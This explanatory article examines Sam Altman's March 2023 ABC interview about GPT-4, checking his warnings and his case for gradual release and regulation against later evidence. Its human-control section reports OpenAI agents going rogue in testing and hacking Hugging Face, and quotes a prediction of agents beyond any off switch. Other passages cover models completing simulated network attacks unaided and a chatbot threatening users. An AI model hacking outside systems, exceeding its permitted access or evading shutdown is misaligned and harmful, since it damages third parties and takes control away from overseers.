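# Sam Altman's March 2023 interview with Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News

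## The interview and the words "a little bit scared"

On 15 March 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, gave an interview to Rebecca Jarvis of the American broadcaster ABC News. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. Altman told Jarvis that people should be happy that he and his colleagues were "a little bit scared". He also warned of disinformation and cyberattacks, defended releasing AI in steps and asked for closer attention from governments. The remark about fear was the most widely repeated, and within weeks critics were asking whether it was a warning or a sales pitch.

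### The people and the model

Altman, then 37, had run Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches young startups, from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024) describes its mission as building "general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits all humanity". By early 2023 the lab was also a business. Its best-known product was ChatGPT, a chatbot it had opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) described how Altman had built the chatbot with billions of dollars from Microsoft.

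Jarvis was ABC's chief business, technology and economics correspondent and the host of *The Dropout*, a podcast about the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos. According to her official biography, DET Press' *Rebecca Jarvis*, she was the first journalist to interview Altman after the GPT-4 launch. She also interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and ABC combined their answers in its coverage.

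In March 2023, ABC used two figures to explain why the company mattered. On the day GPT-4 launched, the website of Good Morning America, the network's morning programme, reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within a few months. The figure came from a study by the bank UBS, which found that TikTok had taken nine months to reach the same number and Instagram nearly three years. The other figure was GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers, which was in the 90th percentile, up from the 10th for the previous model.

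OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a more mixed picture of the model. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, though only a small group of users could try this at first, and it outscored most human candidates on many exams. ABC called its SAT mathematics result near-perfect, but it scored 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile. ABC also said it could code proficiently in most programming languages. In OpenAI's tests, it solved 67 percent of a set of short Python tasks but only 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was below the 5th percentile. It knew little about events after September 2021. It still made up facts, although it scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on factual questions that OpenAI had designed to provoke errors. Altman called it "still flawed, still limited" in a tweet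 on its release.

The 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4's bar exam score was inflated. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, traced it to score charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was slightly below the middle. The model's essays ranked lower than its multiple-choice answers in each comparison. Martínez still regarded the improvement over the previous model as impressive, and the correction doesn't change that. But Jarvis's premise, late in the interview, that the technology "can beat most humans" at the bar exam relied on the inflated figure.

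### Recording, broadcast and versions

ABC's photographs of the interview are dated 15 March, which fits Altman's reference during the conversation to a teaching feature that OpenAI "showed yesterday in the GPT-4 launch". ABC published its article, Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), on 16 March, and told readers to watch the interview at 6:30 that evening on *World News Tonight with David Muir*. The article mixes quotations from Altman and Murati with paraphrase, and covers misinformation, safeguards, jobs and education.

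Several videos are on ABC pages dated 17 March. The shortest, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), runs 4:36, and ABC captioned it with the "scared" sentence. ABC News' *Inside the mind behind ChatGPT* (2023) runs 8:29 and covers the GPT-4 update, possible misuse and the future of the technology. The longest, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (2023), runs 21:21 and includes Murati. The 16 March article links to a video with that last title, so the long version may have gone online a day before its page date, unless ABC added the link later.

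A Brigham Young University website hosts a timed transcript, *AI Transcript (WEBVTT)*, which ends at 21:22 and so matches the long video. Speech-recognition software evidently produced it, since it has "ChatGBT" for ChatGPT, and it does not name the speakers. The answers from about 2:37 to 7:03 appear to be Murati's, because Jarvis starts afresh there with an interviewee she describes as "one of the people who built this technology". A reader who takes all the answers for Altman's will credit him with remarks that are probably hers, including one about "massive potential negative consequences".

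Even the long video is edited. ABC's article quotes Altman on several points that are not in the transcript, including that humanity has adapted well to technological shifts "over a couple of generations" and that the model is "very much in human control". ABC's writers must have worked from a longer recording. The transcript is therefore useful for checking the wording of what ABC broadcast, but a remark's absence from it is weak evidence that Altman never said it.

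### The exchange

The sentence comes less than a minute and a half into the long video. Jarvis had asked Altman what AI would change in one, five and ten years. He declined to forecast. He replied that the exciting part was being "continually surprised by the creative power of all of society", and that humanity as a whole would have to figure out what to do with these tools.

Jarvis picked up the word "surprise" and called it "both exhilarating as well as terrifying to people", because the potential for good came with "a huge number of unknowns" that could turn out very badly. She asked Altman what he thought.

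"We've got to be cautious here," Altman began. He argued that a company cannot do all of this work in a lab and has to bring its products into contact with reality, making its mistakes "while the stakes are low". Still, he thought that "people should be happy that we're a little bit scared of this".

Altman had said "we", so Jarvis asked whether he was a little bit scared himself. "A little bit, yeah, of course," he said. She then asked, "You personally?" Altman answered that if he said he were not, people should "either not trust me or be very unhappy I'm in this job". This exchange lasted about fifteen seconds. Jarvis then asked for the worst possible outcome, and he talked about disinformation and cyberattacks.

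Altman's last answer is a short argument, though he did not spell it out. The natural reading is that an AI executive who denies being scared is either hiding what he thinks, and so should not be trusted, or has failed to grasp the danger, and so should not hold the position. On this reading, some fear is a qualification for the job. The answer does not show how much fear Altman felt or what it would lead him to do differently, and an executive who felt none would have every reason to give the same reply.

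ABC's written article includes the sentence about "we" but omits the personal follow-up. It also places that sentence directly after "We've got to be careful here", dropping the remark about the lab that came between them. The transcript has "cautious" instead of "careful", a trivial difference that may be a software transcription error. The cut matters more because, in the video, "But all of that said" connects the fear to the case for releasing products. Altman's argument is that OpenAI has to put its systems into the world, and that people can take comfort in the company being nervous as it does so. The article presents caution followed by fear, without showing that Altman had just been arguing for release.

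Blaze News did print the follow-up, in the same words as the transcript. Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, opened a podcast episode with a clip of the exchange and published a transcription that names the speakers, confirming that Jarvis asked "You personally" and Altman answered. The clip is cut more tightly than the long video, so that after Jarvis says "terrifying", Altman says only "That's for sure" before the sentence about being scared.

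### What "this" referred to

It is unclear exactly what Altman was scared of, because "this" has no clear referent, but the conversation suggests something broader than ChatGPT. Jarvis had opened with the effects of artificial intelligence over as much as a decade, and she called the unknowns terrifying. Just before the remark, Altman had been talking about a kind of work and about releasing "these products," in the plural. Blaze News took Jarvis to be asking whether he personally feared ChatGPT, which is an understandable reading because GPT-4 was the occasion for the interview.

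His other answers further narrow what he meant by "this". When Jarvis asked whether the model could become more powerful than the humans in charge of it, he attributed that idea to science-fiction films and described a program that sits on a server and waits for input. He told her that ChatGPT could not form plans of its own, though he could imagine other kinds of AI doing so in "the far future". The dangers he volunteered were things that people might do with the models. On this evidence, he meant AI as a developing technology that society would use in ways nobody could predict, rather than GPT-4 as an agent in its own right.

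The phrase was also mild by Altman's own standards. Two months earlier, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT...* (Bove, 2023) had reported that he described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us". He did not withdraw that description in the ABC exchange. Speaking to a general television audience, he chose milder words and tied them to a reason for trusting his company.

### The benefits, and the rest of the conversation

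In the remaining time, Jarvis asked how the technology would affect the 2024 presidential election, and Altman admitted he did not know. She asked whether ChatGPT would kill off Google, which he thought was the wrong way to look at a different kind of product. She also brought up Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI who had since left. Musk had complained of ChatGPT's inaccuracies and tweeted that the world needed a "TruthGPT". Altman agreed that such systems should tell the truth but said he did not know the full context of the tweet. He said the two men still spoke and agreed on more than they disagreed on, above all on the importance of navigating the risks. He conceded that the model would confidently state things that were "entirely made up", and said he wanted people to think of it as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database".

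Altman had the most to say about education. He said everyone could have "an incredible educator in our pocket", fitted to the individual learner. When Jarvis raised cheating and laziness, he answered that schools had changed what they taught and tested when calculators arrived. He said an overworked teacher could send a pupil to ChatGPT to talk through a difficult concept, and GPT-4 could act as a Socratic tutor, teaching by asking questions. He predicted that children then starting school would graduate "smarter and more capable than we can imagine". He cited no studies, relying instead on what teachers had told him and the success he said students were already having with ChatGPT, which was less than four months old.

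Altman promised medical advice for everybody "beyond what we can get today". There was some support for this in OpenAI's technical report on the model he had just released, which scored 75 percent on a self-assessment programme for medical knowledge, up from 53 percent for its predecessor. The same report calls for great care with the model's output wherever the stakes are high, which would include most medical advice. Altman also looked forward to creative tools for solving new problems and a "co-pilot" for every profession, like the one programmers already had. He said that together these would bring a higher standard of living.

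According to ABC's article, Altman believes the uses of ChatGPT outweigh its risks. The paraphrase is fair, although he never says this so neatly in the long video. He called AI "the greatest technology humanity has yet developed" and, moments later, granted that it had a "huge potential downside". His test of success was whether most people would come to think they were much better off than before. When Jarvis asked why he had created something with such dangers, he seems to have replied partly with questions, though the transcript doesn't label the speakers. He asked whether she would push a button to stop AI if it meant giving up the chance to cure all diseases, or to educate every child in the world very well. Jarvis then seems to have asked whether he would push it if there were a 5 percent chance that AI would end the world. Altman said that he would push a button to slow it down.

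## The warnings about disinformation, cyberattacks and jobs

When Jarvis asked for the worst possible outcome, Altman replied that there was "a set of very bad outcomes" and named two, large-scale disinformation and offensive cyberattacks. He also warned of lost jobs and of the model making things up, and offered reassurance that people were in control of it. Only his remark about jobs included a time limit, and it was a rough one. His warnings about disinformation and cyberattacks were about what "could" happen, so a single case is enough to confirm each. A more useful test is how much of each has happened since, and how much of that required AI.

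### Disinformation and the 2024 election

Altman told Jarvis he was "particularly worried" about people using the models for large-scale disinformation, which is false content spread on purpose, but he did not explain how that would work. The obvious mechanism is that a program that writes fluent text on request lets one person do the work of many writers. He described a different mechanism at a Senate hearing that May. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) quotes him there on the ability of models to manipulate and persuade people through "one-on-one interactive disinformation", which he called a significant concern with an election coming the next year.

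He had been vaguer about that election with Jarvis. He admitted that he did not know what would happen, but said OpenAI was monitoring closely and could change the rules or "turn things off".

Several groups counted uses of generative AI in the 2024 elections, and most started from incidents that someone had already noticed. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, made the widest search. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, and four-fifths of those countries had at least one. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while almost half had no known source. In the descriptions the panel collected, 69 percent of the incidents had a harmful role. That figure may be too high, because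 IPIE (2025) built the database from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a sinister fake than a dull one. A news report that describes an incident as harmful also doesn't measure its effect on voters.

Two other counts cover deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial images, recordings or videos, usually of real people. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 133 of them in 30 countries and finds a significant deepfake campaign in 39 percent of the elections held since autumn 2023. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) gathered 231 from social media around the American presidential election, using an existing incident database, fact-checkers and news alerts. Their method would miss any fake that no journalist or fact-checker picked up. They covered eight months,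 but 149 of the deepfakes appeared on six days in mid-August, and on the median day they found none.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined whether AI had made a difference, using all 78 cases in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to produce something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count for the American election, in which "cheap fakes" that needed no AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

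Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the hard part of disinformation is getting people to see it and believe it. AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and the people most likely to accept a false story are those who already agree with its message. This argument is strong for individual fakes but weaker against Altman's worry about scale, because a few hundred dollars per video is a trivial expense for one fake but a serious one for ten thousand. They also acknowledge that the database may have gaps.

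In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI-generated content appeared in 24.7 million posts about the American election from July to September 2024. They used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to identify AI images, and a smaller program they had trained on human and AI-written tweets to identify AI text. They judged about 12 percent of the images and 1.4 percent of the texts to be AI-generated. A tenth of the accounts that spread AI images were responsible for 80 percent of them. The text figure is unreliable because, if the detector wrongly flagged just one human post in a hundred, those errors would make up most of the 1.4 percent. The image figure is more reliable, but it includes jokes and obvious fantasies as well as attempts to deceive.

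There is little sign that this material had much effect. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of images from the same election, found that AI content drew less engagement than other content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, but Carrier Management (2024) reported that misinformation experts also thought AI content had so far failed to sway public opinion significantly.

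Altman had noticed the same thing by May 2024, six months before the American vote. "We have not seen the predicted flood of misinformation yet," he said in a public conversation transcribed in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), adding that it might still come. He thought that platforms and the public had built up defences against "more of the same", and that monitoring should focus on one-to-one persuasion, the danger he had described to the Senate. The 2024 counts do not test that version of the warning, because they cover public posts and reported incidents and would miss a chatbot that persuades a voter in a private conversation.

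Political use of AI has grown since the interview. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on the websites, X posts and emails of US candidates from 2023 to 2025, starting from a list of 12,977 names. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns that used it heavily often failed to disclose it. They also cite an estimate of nearly $80 million for broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 election cycle. These findings measure the use of AI, whether a candidate has ChatGPT draft a policy page or fakes a video, and most of that use may be harmless.

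### Influence campaigns in 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence about organised deception comes from OpenAI, which can see what people do with its models. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they set up a sham research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's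 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a scale for grading influence campaigns, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the operators mostly used the chatbot for office work, writing reports to an unknown superior.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under their names. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. They also used it to generate social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

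Those comments come closest in either case to the mass-produced disinformation that Altman's words suggest, and almost nobody paid attention to them. The parts that worked depended on people, such as editors who accepted a pitch or researchers who did honest work for a dishonest employer. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) similarly reported that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution. OpenAI thought the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

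In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described another such case, in which a separate group of accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI can report only on operators it caught using its products, so the most skilful campaigns may be missing from this evidence.

### Hallucination

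A model can also spread falsehoods without anyone intending it to. Altman said he tried to caution people most about what he called the "hallucinations problem", in which the model confidently states things it has made up. The danger, he said, is that people come to rely on the model because it is "right so often", and stop checking. Even so, he thought AI was on course to create "much more truth in the world".

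Models released since GPT-4 still hallucinate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, when a model fails to answer correctly, it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. But the wide gap between leading models suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models guess.

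### Cyberattacks

Altman said that because the systems were "getting better at writing computer code", people could use them to attack other computers. In March 2023 this was a warning about where the technology was heading. GPT-4 handled short programming tasks fairly well but did badly on hard problems and in programming contests. Although contest problems don't measure hacking ability, a model that failed so many of them was unlikely to be able to break into a company's network alone.

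By December 2026, OpenAI's models could do that in a simulation. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, builds cyber ranges, artificial computer networks for testing attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker, as they had in the earlier test, so a model had to find an unintended weakness.

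GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that the AI Security Institute ran for comparison, failed every time. The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

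The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute also tested the models without their cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where those safeguards apply. Twelve successes on one network are also weaker evidence than one success on each of 12 networks. But none of this accounts for the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the speed of the change is hard to dispute. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

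Altman's inference that people could use such models for attacks has therefore held up. A model can now carry out an attack from start to finish for less than the price of a cheap laptop. A test on an artificial network cannot show how much damage criminals or governments have done with such models.

### Human control

Altman was reassuring about human control of AI. He described the model as a program that waits for someone's input, and told Jarvis that there was a kill switch, in that any engineer could disable the model or replace it with a new version. He worried more about which humans would have control, and mentioned authoritarian governments. If AI systems did one day make their own plans, he expected them to be "different setups that are not a large language model".

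This was a fair description of ChatGPT in March 2023, but as a forecast it held for less than four years. By 2026 developers were using language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them. Altman's sentence about waiting for an input remains literally true, because an agent still starts from somebody's instruction, but it is no longer very reassuring. In its quickest run on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra worked for more than five hours without human help, and the person who gives the first instruction may have little idea what the system is doing by the fourth hour.

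Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents went rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Altman told him that people should not read too much into one incident, but that models were becoming superhuman in many respects and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further in a published memo, predicting agents that would not run in "any single place that a human can pull the plug on". Nothing in Allen's article suggests that such agents exist yet. If they did, Altman's kill switch would not work on them, and even a working switch cannot undo what an agent has already done on somebody else's computers.

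### Jobs

Altman accepted Jarvis's premise that AI would eliminate many existing jobs, but argued that people's demand for new things is limitless and that they had found new work after every great technological change. He said humanity had adapted to such changes over a couple of generations, but if some of the shifts came within "a single digit number of years", that was "the part I worry about the most".

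Altman continued to worry about jobs after the interview. In June 2023, Shin quoted his prediction that many customer service and data entry jobs would go "pretty quickly". At Brookings in May 2024, he named the speed and size of the economic change as his greatest concern. He conceded that GPT-4 had had no "huge detectable impact on the economy", and he feared that people would conclude the problem wasn't real.

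Figures from late 2026 are consistent with his warning about jobs but don't confirm it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring, not layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause.

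Their caution is justified, because the decline began the month after the interview, when few employers could have reorganised their work around a model that was only weeks old. If Altman was right that GPT-4 had left no large mark on the economy by May 2024, something else must explain most of the first year's fall, though AI could still account for a growing share of what followed. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check. A shortfall in hiring differs from the sudden loss of jobs that Jarvis described, because it affects people who are trying to start a career and is harder to see.

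### Which warnings came true

Two of the warnings have proved correct. Language models can now carry out a serious cyberattack without help, and they still produce confidently worded claims that are made up.

The warning about disinformation has partly come true. Governments and campaigns use the models for propaganda, and some of the falsehoods have spread widely, but the flood people expected in 2024 did not arrive. Nobody has yet measured the private, one-to-one persuasion that Altman came to fear more.

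It is not yet clear whether Altman's warning about jobs was right, and the timeframe he gave runs until the early 2030s. A clearer answer would need evidence that hiring has fallen most in the occupations where employers use AI most.

His remarks on human control were a reassurance, and they have aged worse than any of his warnings.

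## The case for gradual release and for regulation

Altman concluded from the dangers he described to Jarvis that OpenAI should keep releasing its models to the public, one version at a time, and that governments should prepare to regulate them. OpenAI calls this release policy iterative deployment.

### How release might make AI safer

Jarvis asked why OpenAI would "put this out for the world" before it knew that guardrails were in place. Altman gave several reasons over the course of the interview. He argued that releasing a model reveals harms the developer could not foresee in a laboratory, because the public will try things its own staff would not. Mistakes do the least harm while models are weak, so the developer should make them early and use the lessons in its next model. Gradual release also gives people time "to update, to react, to get used to this technology", and gets governments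 to start paying attention. The alternative, as he put it, was for OpenAI to work in secret until it had "GPT-7" and then release it to the world all at once, which he thought had "a lot more downside".

Murati told Good Morning America that ChatGPT was open to the public mainly because "we're gathering a lot of feedback". She said OpenAI looked at what people used it for and where it failed, then stepped in to improve it. In BYU's transcript, a speaker who is probably Murati says OpenAI first offers a model "in very constrained ways", and gives the example that GPT-4 was much less likely than earlier systems to help with bomb-making. The speaker didn't say whether OpenAI had learned how to block such requests from the public's use or from its own testers, so the example shows a safeguard but doesn't show that feedback from the public release led to it.

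Altman gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a better example, in which outsiders found a fault and the next model had less of it. Fridman recorded the conversation on the Monday after GPT-4's launch, five days after the ABC interview, and published it on 25 March. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman admits that he was not proud of the bias ChatGPT showed when it came out, and says that many of its critics found GPT-4 much better.

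He also gave Fridman a reason for releasing early that he had not given Jarvis. He was "very afraid" of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, perhaps in days. He thought it would be safest for that transition to start soon and go slowly, with institutions adapting to weak systems first. He acknowledged that many people who work on AI safety thought OpenAI's releases were "really bad", though he said even they saw some benefit in giving the world time to adapt.

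### What the laboratory already knew

The two harms Altman named to Jarvis are poor examples of what a laboratory cannot foresee, because OpenAI's testers had studied both before the launch. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the testers found that the model could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. Outside security experts found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was bad at writing code to exploit them.

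The laboratory work was also unfinished. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found early versions ineffective, but it could not fine-tune them and did not test the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that the centre would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities, but it released GPT-4 without waiting. Altman could fairly reply that OpenAI had finished the model about seven months earlier and spent the time on testing, audits and advice from safety experts. Still, although the limits of laboratory tests are a reason to keep monitoring a model after release, they do not justify releasing it before the tests are complete.

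OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credits iterative deployment with improving the company's safety systems. This claim is plausible, but a fair test would compare what OpenAI learned from the public with what it could have learned from a smaller or later release.

### Pace, competition and scale

Altman had published a fuller version of his argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that if OpenAI really wanted society to adjust gradually, it would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing another. Instead, it had launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft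 launch its Bing chatbot in February, and it was about to announce GPT-4.

This objection is hard to answer because those who raise it accept Altman's reasoning and want OpenAI to follow it. Gradual release looks cautious in his comparison with a secret GPT-7 only because he leaves out the option of releasing models more slowly.

Alexander also worked out what he guessed were OpenAI's better arguments. A safety-minded developer with a lead might want to keep that lead and use it to pause later, when models are dangerous enough for researchers to learn something useful about controlling them. Rapid research now might also prevent a sudden leap later, because once researchers have found the most efficient methods, further progress depends on buying more hardware, which is slow and conspicuous. And if AI is going to cause a frightening but limited accident, it would be better for that to happen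 years, rather than months, before the truly dangerous systems arrive.

He doubted all of this. Rivals had caught up with OpenAI's language and image models within months, so OpenAI had no lasting lead to save. The safety researchers he talked to were already fully occupied with existing models. The plan also relied on companies becoming careful just when their products were most valuable.

OpenAI knew that releasing models could speed up the competition. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that could make the company change its plans. For the GPT-4 report, OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch might affect what it called acceleration risk. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it less would reduce that risk. OpenAI did not wait, and Altman's ABC interview aired two days after the launch.

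In an October 2023 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting" by rivals. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The three noted that Google had created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. They treated that delay as a costly signal, an action that makes a promise more believable because the company gives something up by taking it.

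In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?*, the journalist Brian Merchant objected to the scale of release, arguing that a company truly worried about the safety of a powerful tool would not "slap it onto a search engine" that billions of people can use. He was referring to Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology and whose chatbot had already threatened some users. That release is hard to reconcile with Murati's "very constrained ways". Altman was probably right when he told Fridman that the creativity of the whole world would beat all the testers OpenAI could hire, but a developer can learn from users without offering a model to billions of people. OpenAI was itself testing GPT-4's image feature with a small group.

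Merchant also pointed out that the low-stakes argument requires the public to trust OpenAI to decide how to release its models, while the company was trying to meet a revenue forecast of $1 billion for the following year. The argument also works only while a model's worst mistakes are merely embarrassing or easy to fix, and Altman did not tell Jarvis how OpenAI would recognise when that was no longer true.

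### Other developers and the demand for rules

Gradual release can make only OpenAI's own models safer. Altman told Jarvis that other developers would not put on "some of the safety limits that we put on it", and that society had "a limited amount of time" to work out how to react and what to regulate. In posts from February, he had written that regulation "will be critical and will take time to figure out" (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers*). He told Fridman it was certain that there would soon be capable open-source models with few or no safety controls.

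Altman was right that one company's restraint does not bind another. The argument was also convenient for OpenAI, because a company that already has safety limits would have to change least under a law requiring them. In the week of the interview, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as one reason for revealing so little about how GPT-4 worked. The warning could be true despite a commercial motive, but that motive makes OpenAI's later record on regulation a better guide than the interview to how much regulation the company wanted.

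Altman's requests of the American government were modest. He wanted officials to "come up to speed quickly" and to "get insight into the top efforts", including OpenAI's own. In his longer-term vision, which he called "one way of many", representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions would write a document setting out what AI systems should do, what they should not do, and which very dangerous things they should never touch. Developers would then use it to govern their models, though he did not say who would check that they had.

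This idea appears in BYU's transcript but not in ABC's written article. Speaking to Fridman five days later, Altman added that handing the job to the United Nations and accepting whatever came back would not work. He said OpenAI was accountable for its systems and knew more than others about what was coming. The two accounts are compatible, but developers help to write the rules only in the later one.

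### Slowing down and the pause letter

Altman told Jarvis that he would push a button to slow AI down, and added that "we will need to figure out ways" to do so over time. He had also put a slowdown in the future in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers signed it. The letter quoted an essay in which Altman wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The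 letter agreed with Altman and argued that this point had already come.

Altman responded in April in a video appearance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He supported more caution but said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a six-month pause would have done OpenAI relatively little harm and held back rivals that were trying to catch up. He therefore seems to have objected to the terms and timing of the commitment. Alexander had already compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is unkind, but it shows the weakness in Altman's position, which was that he supported a slowdown without saying what would trigger it.

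### From licensing to light regulation

On 16 May 2023, Altman called for much more regulation than he had in the Jarvis interview. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences, and that independent experts should audit the models.

A month later, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* reported on European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. That category carries heavy legal duties. Lawmakers later adopted some of the changes OpenAI wanted. The lobbying came before the ABC interview, so it doesn't show that Altman changed his mind afterward. He could also say that he wanted strict rules for powerful future models and not for GPT-3. But OpenAI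 had been seeking lighter treatment under an actual law while Altman publicly called for new ones.

In February 2024, Altman was still warning a summit in Dubai that "very subtle societal misalignments" could do harm without adequate international regulation (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025, however, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for the United States to require government approval before developers released their models. That is difficult to reconcile with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier, since an agency that can withhold a licence can also stop a release.

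### Release and regulation in 2026

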